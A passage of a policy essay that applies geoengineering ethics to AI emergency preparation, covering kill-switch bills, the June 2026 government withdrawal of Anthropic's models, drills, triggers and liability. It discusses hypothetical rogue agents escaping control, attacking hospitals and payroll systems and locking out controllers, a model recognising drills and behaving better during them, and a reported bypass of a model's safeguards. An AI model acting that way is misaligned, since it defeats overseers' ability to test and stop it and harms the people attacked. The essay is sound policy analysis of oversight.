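The center made three charges of differing strength. The first is that Anthropic presents self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage while warning everyone else about it. Both descriptions can be true, so this doesn't show dishonesty, but it does show that Anthropic has a great deal of money at stake in concluding that it should continue. The second charge, that Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause, is more serious, because the company had promised to lose ground for the sake of safety and then withdrew the promise. The evidence for the third, that Anthropic lobbied to weaken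 AI safety bills, is mixed. Mowshowitz judged a leaked bill that Anthropic had drafted to be stronger than its main rival in some ways and weaker in others. It would have overridden so much state law that Mowshowitz wasn't sure it was better than no bill.

More than a thousand people had signed by 24 November. They include several moral philosophers, among them Jeff McMahan and Peter Railton, and the climate campaigner Bill McKibben. They also include Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI who now runs another company, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Some would gain if customers lost faith in Anthropic, so Gardiner's suspicion applies to them as well. People who want AI halted and people who want it accelerated can agree that Anthropic is deceiving itself but disagree about what it should do instead.

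Anthropic does not seem to have publicly answered the statement. It did respond to Coxon's resignation in September, when a spokesperson said the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* adds that Anthropic pointed to its tests for dangerous capabilities and its Responsible Scaling Policy, which by then no longer contained those commitments.

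Amodei makes a better defence in his November essay. He writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission, though he concedes it has made many mistakes. This is the right kind of evidence, because an argument that merely serves a company's interests would not keep costing it money. The six-week training delay is a recent example, though a small one. Zarkesh applies a similar test and is less impressed, having found that the bar for any decision that might put Anthropic behind its rivals was very high.

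These accounts suggest that Anthropic will give up money more readily than its place at the frontier. A company that really made the frontier safer ought to behave that way, but a morally corrupted one would behave in much the same way, so Anthropic's conduct can't show whether it makes the frontier safer. Mowshowitz thinks a company can be the best of the alternatives and still not be good enough. In his view, Anthropic looks great if AI safety mainly requires competence and care, but things look "rather grim for everyone" if the problem is much harder.

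### Should anyone refuse to prepare?

Kill switches could still be a good idea even if the worst view of Anthropic is correct. The case for them doesn't depend on any developer's sincerity, and people with opposite interests accept parts of it. Amodei and Lifland disagree about a pause, but both want the US government to be able to block a dangerous training run, and self-interest can't easily explain that agreement. The claim that the world is safer with Anthropic at the frontier lacks this kind of support from people with opposite interests.

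Refusing to prepare would also hurt people who didn't cause the danger. The tenants of a negligent landlord need carbon monoxide alarms more than other tenants do, and it would be cruel to remove the alarms just so the landlord can't use them as an excuse. Gardiner suggests that some people will find it wrong even to plan for geoengineering while prevention is still possible, because they think all their effort should go into prevention. This is a useful warning about priorities for a developer, but bad advice for a hospital that an escaped agent might attack.

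Svoboda (2015), in *Geoengineering, Agent-Regret, and the Lesser of Two Evils Argument*, accepts that people ought to take the least harmful option in a climate emergency, but argues that they should also feel agent-regret, the particular regret people feel about harm that came from their own actions, even when they acted rightly. A lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own feels it, and we would think less of him if he didn't. Svoboda contrasts this with a "Satisfied Geoengineer", who sprays sulphur because it is the best option left and sees nothing to regret. This person ignores the failures that caused the emergency and the harm that the spraying does.

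Svoboda also points out that the people who cause a climate emergency may not be the people who have to deal with it. In AI they are much more likely to be the same, since the company that trained a dangerous model may also be the one shutting it down. A developer that is satisfied with its emergency response would therefore have less excuse than a geoengineer who feels the same way. Suppose a company stops a rogue agent within a minute and cites the quick shutdown as proof of its responsibility. Shutting the agent down was right, but the company would still have to explain to the hospitals the agent attacked why it had let the agent run.

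## Does preparing for an AI emergency presume it or help bring it about?

The presumed-emergency objection combines three complaints that people often treat as one: that anyone who prepares for an emergency has already assumed prevention will fail, that the preparation makes the emergency more likely, and that calling something an emergency lets officials set ordinary rules aside. These complaints need separate answers because one can apply to an emergency option when the others don't.

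### Which nightmare?

Gardiner doesn't accept a nightmare scenario just because someone has described it. Before anyone prepares for a choice between catastrophe and geoengineering, he wants to know how likely that choice is, whether another emergency matters more, whether there are other options, and whether geoengineering would still be the lesser evil all things considered.

For sulphur, the answers are discouraging. People who speak of a climate emergency usually mean a tipping point, a threshold beyond which part of the climate system shifts into a different state. Horton (2015), in *The Emergency Framing of Solar Geoengineering*, reports that scientists considered about ten regional tipping points plausible, but that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change thought none was simultaneously likely, abrupt and highly damaging. The loss of Arctic summer sea ice came closest, but its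 damage looked manageable. That assessment is more than a decade old.

Sulphur may not suit the emergencies that do happen. Sillmann, Lenton and colleagues (2015), in *Climate emergencies do not justify engineering the climate*, point out that ice sheets and rainforests change slowly, so they may have lost their stability long before anyone notices. Evidence already suggested that warmer oceans had pushed the West Antarctic ice sheet past a tipping point, yet nobody had declared an emergency, and sulphur probably couldn't have reversed the loss. A monsoon can shift abruptly, but the problem is regional, and cooling the whole planet might disturb the rain further. Operators would also have to choose the dose using the same climate models that had failed to predict the tipping point.

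AI planners can make the same mistake of preparing for the wrong emergency. Most incidents listed in the House kill-switch bill involve a system that resists control or pursues its own goals. But in June 2026, the US government shut down two models because officials feared that people could trick one of them into helping with cyberattacks. Nothing on the bill's list clearly covers a vulnerability like that before it has hurt anyone.

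Planning across many scenarios is a good defence against this mistake, and it also answers much of the complaint that preparing presumes failure. In their capability-planning study, Mengesha and colleagues looked for actions that would be useful in many of nearly thirty emergencies, so they did not need to forecast that any of them would happen. Similarly, a ferry company expects its ferries to arrive but buys lifeboats because it believes that one might sink and that lifeboats are worth their price.

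Crutzen's case was different because he relied on a forecast that governments would go on failing to cut emissions. Step 3 of the AI version is the equivalent forecast (the near future will probably be no different). Someone who wants only emergency contacts and fallback procedures doesn't need that step, since a small chance of failure is enough to justify a small expense. Justifying tamper-resistant chips and a treaty organisation requires a more pessimistic forecast, or a reason to want them even if prevention succeeds.

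### The family in the woods

Gardiner's Survival Argument, a parody about a family that trains for wilderness combat, is meant to show what is wrong with some preparation even when the danger is real. He thinks the parents' plan would be unwarranted and "an unacceptable evasion of moral responsibility", because they treat the collapse of society as inevitable when their own generation could still prevent it.

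If the same parents kept a week's drinking water in the cellar and left the children in school, hardly anyone would accuse them of giving up on climate policy. That accusation fits when preparation uses up resources that prevention needs, or when the people preparing could do a lot to reduce the danger but have stopped trying. A developer would resemble the family in the woods if it moved its best safety researchers to shutdown drills because it no longer expected to make its models safe, but a hospital would not resemble them just because it printed its staff rota once a week.

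Suppose, though, that the family builds a fortified camp and buys rifles. The neighbours can't be sure whom the rifles are for, so they buy some too, and the next food shortage is more dangerous than it would have been if everyone had bought tinned beans. Gardiner's version doesn't go this far, but this is where preparing for an emergency starts to cause one. For AI, the equivalent of the rifles is any plan to attack another country's data centres. A government that expects such an attack has reason to hide its data centres, or to finish its most powerful model before the attack comes. Backup software in a hospital gives no foreign government a reason to do either.

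### When preparation makes the crisis likelier

Gardiner warns that research on geoengineering could become a "self-fulfilling prophecy". If it encourages governments to put off cutting emissions, it helps bring about the emergency that was supposed to justify it. There is little evidence on whether a backup plan for AI crises would weaken prevention in this way, and the effect depends heavily on how cautious the developer already was.

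In a note, Gardiner adds that a backup may weaken adaptation, which would leave people less able to cope when the emergency came. The effect could be larger for AI, because most of the organisations that an escaped agent might attack don't control the off switch. If a water company assumes that the developer will turn off any dangerous agent within a minute, it may put off replacing its old passwords. The same incident would then do more damage, even if the developer were just as careful as before.

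Institutions can have the same effect. Gardiner takes from the philosopher Dale Jamieson the idea that big projects gather momentum, so the best time to stop one may be before anyone has spent money or set up offices. Don Maier, commenting on Gardiner's paper, added that institutions compete, so one that promotes geoengineering will probably discourage those that promote emission cuts.

This worry is more convincing for spraying sulphur aerosols than for shutting down AI. An aerosol programme's staff and contractors would expect decades of work once spraying began, but a shutdown team would not. Each shutdown is brief, angers customers and invites an inquiry into whether it was necessary, so the people in charge of the switch are more likely to hesitate too long than to look for excuses to use it.

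The bodies that might run an emergency response are also tiny. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models for the Commerce Department, has about 30 staff and has received about $30 million since 2024, according to Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026). Anthropic raised about 2,700 times that amount in its November share sale. Most institutional effort in AI goes into building it, and an office of 30 people can do little to offset that.

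A long pause would be different, because its inspectors and international headquarters would lose their purpose when it ended. Under a moratorium like MIRI's, the people who worked for it would probably help judge whether further development had become safe. They might be right to keep saying no. But Gardiner's worry about momentum would apply in a different form, since the institution would have an interest in prolonging the emergency measure rather than starting it.

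### Could the switch become a weapon?

Preparation could also cause a crisis more directly if the tool itself is dangerous. In the geoengineering conference paper *In Case of Emergency Press Here*, Markusson warned of the "risk of the technology becoming the emergency". Opponents of the AI Kill Switch Act make a similar argument about attackers.

In the Washington Examiner opinion piece *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (29 July 2026), a group of lawyers and technologists argue that a mandatory kill switch would create new dangers for the infrastructure on which the economy depends, without solving the problem its supporters fear. They imagine a rogue AI that has disabled air traffic control with planes still in the air, is attacking the electricity grid, and has changed the passwords on its own servers to keep its controllers out. They think such scenarios belong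 to science fiction, and would rather have rigorous testing, security by design and resilience than a mandatory switch.

*The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes*, an opinion piece on the cybersecurity news site CyberScoop, describes a kill switch as a backdoor, a weakness that engineers build in on purpose and that attackers will then try to use. It warns that as banks, power grids and water systems come to rely on AI agents, anyone who gained control of the switch could disrupt all of them. A law requiring the switch would also let attackers know that every American agent had one.

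The article's main precedent is the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency developed in 1993 with a built-in way for the government to read messages. According to CyberScoop, researchers found a flaw in 1994 that let unauthorised people exploit the government's access. But the best-known flaw from that year, found by the cryptographer Matt Blaze, let users forge the data field the government relied on, so they could keep the encryption while locking the government out. Blaze's discovery is a better warning that a kill switch might fail when officials need it than that criminals might take it over. CyberScoop also concedes that the Clipper Chip endangered the secrecy of messages, whereas a kill switch endangers the availability of a service.

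A more basic problem is that the developer of an online model can already switch it off. In June, six weeks before Lieu and Moran introduced their bill, Anthropic withdrew two models from all its customers within hours. Companies need this ability for ordinary reasons, such as replacing a faulty version or suspending a customer who hasn't paid. The bill would make companies keep the ability, and might lead them to centralise it, but attackers could already target the controls.

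Preparing for an emergency could make AI systems more attractive targets. A legal duty to obey federal orders quickly gives criminals a reason to forge them, and an engineer who receives a frightening letter late on a Friday has little time to check it. If a public AI service failed closed, as OpenAI's Control Room does, an attacker could also cause an outage just by breaking the safety system.

Some invented numbers illustrate when the risk of a malicious shutdown would outweigh the benefit of a kill switch. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance each year of an AI emergency that would cost $50 billion, and a switch would halve the loss. The switch is then worth $250 million a year. If a malicious shutdown would cost $1 billion, the switch does net harm only if it raises the annual chance of one by more than 25 percentage points. If the economy came to depend on AI so heavily that a malicious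 shutdown would cost $10 billion, and the other figures stayed the same, that threshold would fall to 2.5 points. A kill switch that is worthwhile now could therefore do net harm in ten years, unless its security improves or the people who depend on AI have something to fall back on.

The op-eds identify a real drawback, and they are right to prefer resilience, which would limit the damage from both a rogue agent and a hijacked switch. But losing every commercial model for a day would not be doomsday in 2026. The objection is strongest against adding a remote switch where none existed before, such as to a copy of a model that a power company runs on its own machines, because a law requiring one would give outsiders a new way into those machines.

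### Does pause capacity carry the same risk?

Some preparations can help bring about an emergency, especially chips that stop working without a valid licence. Anyone who stole the key that signs the licences, or blocked the servers that issue them, might be able to stop every chip that relied on them. This would be worse than an attack on one developer's switch, because the chips could be running several companies' models as well as work unrelated to AI. CyberScoop objects to the Chip Security Act, another bill before Congress, on these grounds, and describes it as requiring kill switches in the chips themselves.

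Inspectors, cameras and sales records carry much less of this risk, because stealing a list of what is in a data centre doesn't give anyone the ability to switch it off. The list could still help a saboteur or an enemy air force. The MIRI treaty's drafters think intelligence services can probably already find the large sites, so an international register would mainly expose smaller ones.

The prospect of a pause could also lead companies to speed up the work it is meant to stop. If a company expects a ban on large training runs from 1 January, it has a strong reason to start its largest run in December and to buy chips while it still can. Governments could reduce the rush by applying the ban to runs already under way. A kill switch doesn't create this incentive, because a company gains nothing if an accident happens sooner.

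### Emergencies are declared

The remaining complaint, which critics of geoengineering developed in some detail, is about what the word "emergency" permits. Sillmann and colleagues argue that people declare emergencies rather than discover them. Scientists can measure how fast an ice sheet is melting, but whether that counts as an emergency also depends on values, interests, and who has the authority to decide. A declaration brings a "state of exception" in which governments suspend normal procedures and deliberate less.

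Horton, who also co-wrote that paper with six others, breaks the idea into three parts: a high risk of serious loss, a need to act fast, and a belief that the proposed response is essential. Each involves judgment. He recalls that the Roman Republic appointed temporary dictators to deal with threats, until the office helped destroy the Republic, and that India's government used "internal disturbance" to justify suspending civil rights from 1975 to 1977. He thinks institutions can restrain emergency powers, but he would still stop framing sulphur spraying as an emergency response. He finds "peak shaving" more promising, in which operators gradually increase spraying to a modest level and reduce it as emissions fall.

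Markusson, Ginn and colleagues (2014), in *'In case of emergency press here'*, approach the question through international law, where a state facing "grave and imminent peril" can sometimes plead necessity for an otherwise unlawful act. Abrupt climate change is hard to predict, and scientists need time to agree that it is coming. By the time they could prove the peril, acting might be pointless, so governments are tempted to act before they have proof. Markusson and colleagues think this style of argument tends to close down discussion, but they don't expect it to disappear and consider ignoring it dangerous. They would rather people worked to "defuse and disarm" it.

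Hulme (2019), another of the seven, adds that an emergency narrows policy goals to a few indicators. For AI, the obvious indicator is the number of operations in a training run. Inspectors can count these operations, but they would learn little from the count about whether people are misusing an existing model.

The temptation to act without proof is in one way stronger for AI, because nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it. But an AI shutdown is usually much easier to reverse than a change to the monsoon. That makes acting early more defensible, and also makes it easier for officials to act on weak evidence, since they can tell themselves they will soon undo any mistake.

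### Eighteen days in June

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order for a voluntary scheme to test advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly did not create mandatory licences. A week later, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

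Then researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. According to Rasser, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the findings to the Treasury Secretary, and a 24-hour scramble followed. It ended on 12 June with the Commerce Department's letter.

In the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it now needed an individual licence to provide either model to any "foreign person", wherever they were. He cited laws on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence, but did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to a Bloomberg story carried by News Times (2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

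Writing three days later in *Lawfare*, Rozenshtein summarized the reasons each side gave in public. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner had shown how to get past Fable's safeguards, that the result could make a cyberweapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow trick, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It said that the flaws found this way were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too.

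On Horton's three tests, the two sides disagreed about how serious the risk was, and therefore how urgent. Anthropic later produced some evidence on whether the response was essential. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight models Anthropic tried could produce the one attack demonstration that Fable 5 had produced. If so, an attacker who lost access to Fable 5 could have used another model that evening, and the shutdown achieved very little. Anthropic had a strong interest in that result, and the government has published nothing that would let outsiders check it.

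The legal basis was uncertain as well. Rozenshtein thought the department had probably used an "is informed" letter, which immediately requires one company to get a licence, without public consultation. Officials had sent such letters before to block sales of advanced chips to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that they are normally secret. Export controls have not usually covered foreigners who use American software over the internet, and in January the House passed a bill to extend them to remote access, which suggests that existing law was unclear. Rozenshtein suggested that a model's dangerous outputs might count as controlled technology, but an essay in the Harvard Law Review objects that the letter named the models themselves and did not mention particular outputs.

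No court ruled on any of this. Anthropic chose to cooperate with the government rather than go to court, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). On 18 June, members of Congress sent Lutnick questions about what they called a significant new application of export controls, in a letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026). Five days later Legion LegalTech, a company that used Anthropic's models, sued, saying that losing access was eroding its viability as a business. It dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, published by its lawyers' firm, Spencer Fane.

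The government allowed a set of vetted American organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time, but it also refused more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models and a share of its computing power for testing. Fortune (2026) reported that Lutnick said officials had spent the two weeks making sure Fable had "alignment" with American interests. In July a senior Commerce official, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that no other agencies had reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026).

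### Preparing rules as well as tools

In June, the government declared what was in effect an emergency under a 2018 law written with other technologies in mind, although Congress had not passed a kill-switch law and the administration had just disavowed licensing. Refusing to prepare for AI emergencies did not prevent the use of emergency power, and it let officials use that power without having to publish reasons, consult other agencies or meet a deadline.

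This weakens the third complaint as an argument against preparation. Opposing emergency plans would not be enough to prevent abuse, because a frightened government will use whatever powers it has. A law written in advance can at least require evidence and a time limit. Rozenshtein similarly concluded that Congress should set meaningful standards and a defined process if Washington means to switch frontier models on and off. Amodei had asked for something like this a few days before the letter arrived, including protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Anthropic had some reason to worry about favouritism, since the Pentagon had labelled it a supply-chain risk earlier in the year and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order.

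Rasser proposes a new agency that would review an urgent claim within 72 hours and could then issue a temporary order. The agency would have to publish a written determination within 30 days, which courts could review, and the order would lapse if the agency missed its deadlines. Responses would range from a patch for a narrow trick to an emergency order for an acute threat. This is the closest thing in AI to the gradual measures Horton prefers. It would not necessarily have restored the models sooner, since a temporary order could last longer than the 18 days they were down, but officials would have had to check Amazon's claim before acting and could have asked for a patch.

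The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, draws a less favorable lesson from the same events. All software has vulnerabilities, and the institute asks whether the government now has a kill switch for American AI companies every time somebody reports one. The institute has a point, since officials might be more willing to use a well-designed legal power than to stretch an old law.

A more precise power could also last longer. The June order affected Americans too. According to CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, it hurt the cyber defenders it was meant to help and angered Europeans. These problems gave both sides a reason to settle quickly. If Anthropic had been able to block only foreigners, Americans would hardly have noticed, and the order might still be in force.

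A new law also wouldn't automatically remove the government's existing powers. Even if the House bill had been law in June, with its required consultations and right of appeal, the Commerce Department could still have sent its export-control letter. A government with two ways to stop a model will tend to choose the one with fewer conditions, so Congress would have to restrict this use of export controls when it created a better process.

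## Which conditions would make emergency preparation less hazardous?

Gardiner followed his objections with conditions in 2018, when he and fellow philosopher Augustin Fragnière published the Tollgate Principles, ten requirements for geoengineering policy from research through to use. They were responding to the Oxford Principles, five shorter rules that British academics had proposed in 2009, which they thought left out too much of the ethics.

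Several of the ten principles carry over to AI. Two allow a technique to count in policy only if an ethically defensible form of it would be feasible in time and reasonably predictable. An untested off switch fails that requirement. Another principle is to check whether a policy that includes geoengineering is better than the alternatives, and the same check is fair for any kill-switch law. Under a further principle, decision-makers should act for a public that is global, intergenerational and ecological. The global part matters for AI, since foreign customers had no say when the US government stopped two models in June. Future generations matter more to a long pause than to a one-day shutdown, and the ecological part hardly applies.

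The principle on consultation needs adapting for AI emergencies. Gardiner and Fragnière want decision-makers to notify and consult the people affected before they act, but there would be no time for that once an AI agent was out of control in a payroll system. Officials would have to consult hospitals, cloud companies and foreign governments earlier, while writing the plan.

### Drills that can fail

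False confidence is the easiest hazard to reduce, because a company can find out whether its shutdown switch works by using it. California's expert panel would require developers of large AI systems to demonstrate that they can shut their models down, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026). That is a good start, but a switch that works only half the time would still have a 50% chance of passing a single demonstration.

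A company would need 29 successful drills in a row to show with 95 percent confidence that a switch works at least 90 percent of the time. Three in a row would show, with the same confidence, that it works more than 36 percent of the time. Below that level, the overconfident company in the switch model would have been safer with no switch. The law should therefore require regular drills and a published count of failures.

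The company has to define failure before a drill, for example as any agent still running after ten minutes. It shouldn't warn the night shift. Some drills should include the cloud company and a large customer, because much of the delay in a real incident comes from finding the right person to call.

Someone other than the organization being tested should also run the drills. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the AI companies. The panel suggests that the state consider assigning auditors instead of letting companies hire their own. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already does something similar for power plants, staging mock attacks on them and reporting the results to Congress every year.

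Tabletop exercises test people's decisions by having them talk through an imagined crisis. In RAND's "Robot Insurgency" exercise, which the research organisation wrote up in 2025, participants played senior US officials facing AI-driven cyberattacks. Their response depended heavily on who or what they thought was behind the attacks. This suggests that officials should practise working out the source of an attack as well as ordering a response, though an exercise can't show whether the response would have stopped the attacks.

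Drills can cover only the failures that somebody has thought of. A capable model may also recognise a drill and behave better than it would in a real emergency. Publishing drill failures helps attackers a little, although a failure rate helps them much less than a description of the fault. Drills also will not remove the temptation to take more risk when an emergency switch works.

### No credit for the switch

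To keep emergency options from weakening prevention, a law can require developers to meet all their other duties even when they have these options. This is hard to enforce, since companies don't announce when having an emergency option led them to do less safety work.

A more practical rule would require companies and auditors to judge whether a model is safe enough to release as if the switch would fail. A reader could check whether a company had followed the rule by crossing out every sentence in its safety argument that relies on a shutdown and seeing whether the rest still supports release. In the switch model, a company that followed this rule would be as cautious as it would be without the switch, and the public would get the switch's full benefit.

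The drawback is that a company would get no credit for building a good switch, so it might build a cheap one. The law would have to require the switch separately and test it with drills. The rule would also delay some releases that a reliable switch would have made reasonably safe.

California's recommendations of 18 November combine the two kinds of duty. According to the Governor of California's announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set baseline safety standards and require independent testing at every stage from training to deployment. It would also have the power to order an emergency shutdown and to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

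But these are recommendations, and the legislature could pass the shutdown power without the rest. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly to put "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority into law", which is roughly the emergency half of the package.

A proposed California ballot initiative would make one commission responsible for both prevention and emergency response. According to the state's Legislative Analyst's Office, the commission would review companies' protection plans, certify them each year, and issue emergency orders to address imminent catastrophic harm. Because the commission would have to deal with emergencies, it would have a good reason to take prevention seriously. But it might hesitate to declare an emergency at a company whose plan it had just certified.

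None of this controls what legislators do while they are writing the rules. If they set weak safety standards because they know there will be a switch, an auditor who faithfully ignores the switch will still apply weak standards.

### Who decides, what stops and when

Klaassen and Frazier (2026) write in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that lawmakers want kill switches, but that it remains "dangerously unclear" who would activate them, what they would shut off and when that would be justified. Three American proposals answer these questions very differently.

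| | House AI Kill Switch Act | California's recommendations | Anthropic's draft bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting two other officials | State officials | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
| What can stop | An account, a pattern of use or the whole system | A company's model | A model's release or use |
| When | After a "covered incident", which need not have hurt anyone | In an emergency, when the company refuses to act | When there is a foreseeable, imminent risk of very large harm |
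| The court's part | Hears a challenge after the order | For legislation to settle | Decides before anything stops |

Anthropic had been circulating its draft bill in Congress when Politico published it on 16 October. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that, under the draft, the harm would have to exceed $1 billion in damage, or 50 people killed or seriously injured. It would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

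The Commerce Department would then have to make a detailed case to the court. Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to the independent evaluators who had examined the model. The judge would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, who had challenged Amodei over Anthropic's restraint, points out that the draft doesn't require the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model running.

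Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the court's role in a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He wrote that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs guarding against abuse, but that the bar for using it can't be so high that nobody ever does. He compared the arrangement to how courts handle urgent workplace dangers.

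Mowshowitz replies that officials should take the model down first and argue about it later. He also uses the workplace comparison to support his own position. Under the US workplace safety law, the government can get a temporary restraining order from a judge, lasting at most five days, without first notifying the employer. The comparison therefore supports both a court's involvement and a fast, one-sided first decision that expires. Anthropic's draft would be much better if it also copied the provision for temporary orders.

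The draft's other safeguard against abuse is to give only one authority the power to suspend a model. It prohibits any other federal department, agency or officer from doing so, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). But Cimino says the draft would leave export controls and other national security powers in place. On his reading, the Commerce Department could avoid the judge by sending another letter like the one in June.

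California's trigger would let the state step in when a company refuses to contain its system, so officials would normally have to ask the company first, which the strict draft doesn't require. Asking takes minutes and would prevent many unnecessary orders. It wouldn't always settle the matter, because a company can agree that there is a problem and still disagree about the remedy. The two sides may also dispute what the company refused to do, as they did with Anthropic in June.

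### One incident under two rules

A hypothetical incident illustrates the losses that a strict trigger can cause and prevent. At nine on Sunday evening, a developer learns that an agent running on its model seems to be breaking into small firms' payroll systems. The agent has reached ten firms so far, and each break-in costs $1 million. Stopping the model would cost its other customers $50 million a day.

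Under the strict rule, which resembles Anthropic's draft, officials must persuade a judge that more than $1 billion of damage is imminent. Gathering evidence and having a hearing takes them until nine on Wednesday morning. Under the loose rule, a named official may stop a model on reasonable suspicion that it is out of control, and signs the order at nine on Monday morning. The order lapses after 48 hours unless a judge extends it.

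Suppose the alarm is real and the number of victims doubles every 12 hours. The agent has reached 20 firms by Monday's order and would reach 320 by Wednesday's. The loose rule prevents $300 million of damage and costs $100 million in extra interruption. Suppose instead that the alarm is false, because the firms had hired someone to test their security and nobody told the official. The loose rule then wastes $100 million, while the strict rule costs nothing. On average, the loose rule is better if more than a third of such alarms are real.

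The answer changes enormously with the speed of the attack.

| Victims double every | Damage by Monday's order | Damage by Wednesday's order | Loose rule is better if the chance of a real attack exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | $14 million | $57 million | Never better |
| 12 hours | $20 million | $320 million | 33% |
| 6 hours | $40 million | $10.2 billion | 1% |

The strict rule might not permit a stop even on Wednesday, because the developer's lawyers could argue that the agent was running out of easy targets. If victims kept doubling every 12 hours, the damage would pass $1 billion early on Thursday, and a judge who trusted that projection should grant the order. But if the agent would have stopped at 500 firms, the lawyers would be right, and the law would have allowed half a billion dollars of damage.

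Real incidents have also fallen below that threshold. Bot Mutiny, summarising Politico, reports that none of the summer's known incidents appears to have caused widespread deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. The draft's test is risk rather than damage already done, so a judge could still have acted, but officials would have had to base their case on what might have happened next.

The best way to ease the trade-off is to make the shutdown narrower. If the developer could suspend only the account running the agent, at a cost of $1 million a day, the loose rule would be worthwhile in the 12-hour case whenever the chance of a real attack exceeded 0.7 percent. An official could reasonably suspend an account on suspicion, but withdrawing a model from everyone should require better evidence and a judge's approval within days. Feldgoise and colleagues recommend searching for the least disruptive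 measure, and this is a reason to require that search by law.

Reporting rules matter as well, because an official can't act on an incident that nobody has reported. California allows 15 days to report a critical incident, or 24 hours if it threatens someone's life or health. The panel would cut the 15 days to 48 hours. That would be a great improvement, but an attack that doubles in size every six hours would still grow 256-fold in that time.

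The calculation assumes honest officials. A dishonest official could use the loose rule to punish a company, then sign a new order as soon as the first lapsed. The law could forbid a second order on the same evidence and require officials to publish their reasons, but threats would be much harder to control. Mowshowitz, who wants models taken down first, particularly worries about them. A company that fears losing its main product for two days may do what an official wants before there is any order for a court to review.

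### Who pays

Gardiner argues that people who create a danger owe its victims more than a working off switch. If so, the law needs a way to enforce that obligation, and the ordinary way is liability. In November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI to hold it legally responsible for cyberattacks by its agents, Lost Coast Outpost reported. Cimino says that Anthropic's draft would preserve the states' common law on liability.

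Liability also changes a developer's financial incentives. If the developer that bought a switch instead of repairing its agent had expected to pay for the hospitals' losses, the repair would have been cheaper.

Companies will want insurance against such bills, and insurance can bring back the original moral hazard. Insurers can reduce this hazard by charging more to companies whose switches fail their drills. But Weil and Arnold (2025) argue in *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report*, a response to an earlier California report on frontier AI, that insurance complements clear liability and can't replace it. A developer that doesn't expect to pay for the harm it causes has little reason to buy insurance, whatever the premium.

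A shutdown harms the customers who lose the service. If the alarm is real, the developer should compensate them. If it is false, there is a good case for making the government pay, since that is fair to the developer and discourages careless orders. But an official worried about a $100 million bill may also wait too long in a real emergency. A compensation fund could pay customers immediately and later recover the money from whichever side was at fault.

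AI companies could pay into such a fund according to how much computing power they use. To cover a 1 percent annual chance of a $50 billion disaster, they would have to contribute $500 million a year. After ten years without a disaster, the fund would hold $5 billion, a tenth of what it might need. The American nuclear industry handles this problem by having each operator buy its own insurance and promise further payments if any operator's reactor has an accident too large for that insurance. This pool of about $16 billion gives every operator a reason to care whether the others are careful. In return, the law caps what the industry owes, so the public would still have to pay part of the cost of a large enough accident.

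Even without a cap on liability, a company can't pay more than it owns. Liability therefore gives it no more reason to avoid a $50 trillion disaster than one just large enough to bankrupt it, and nobody would be alive to make a claim after an extinction.
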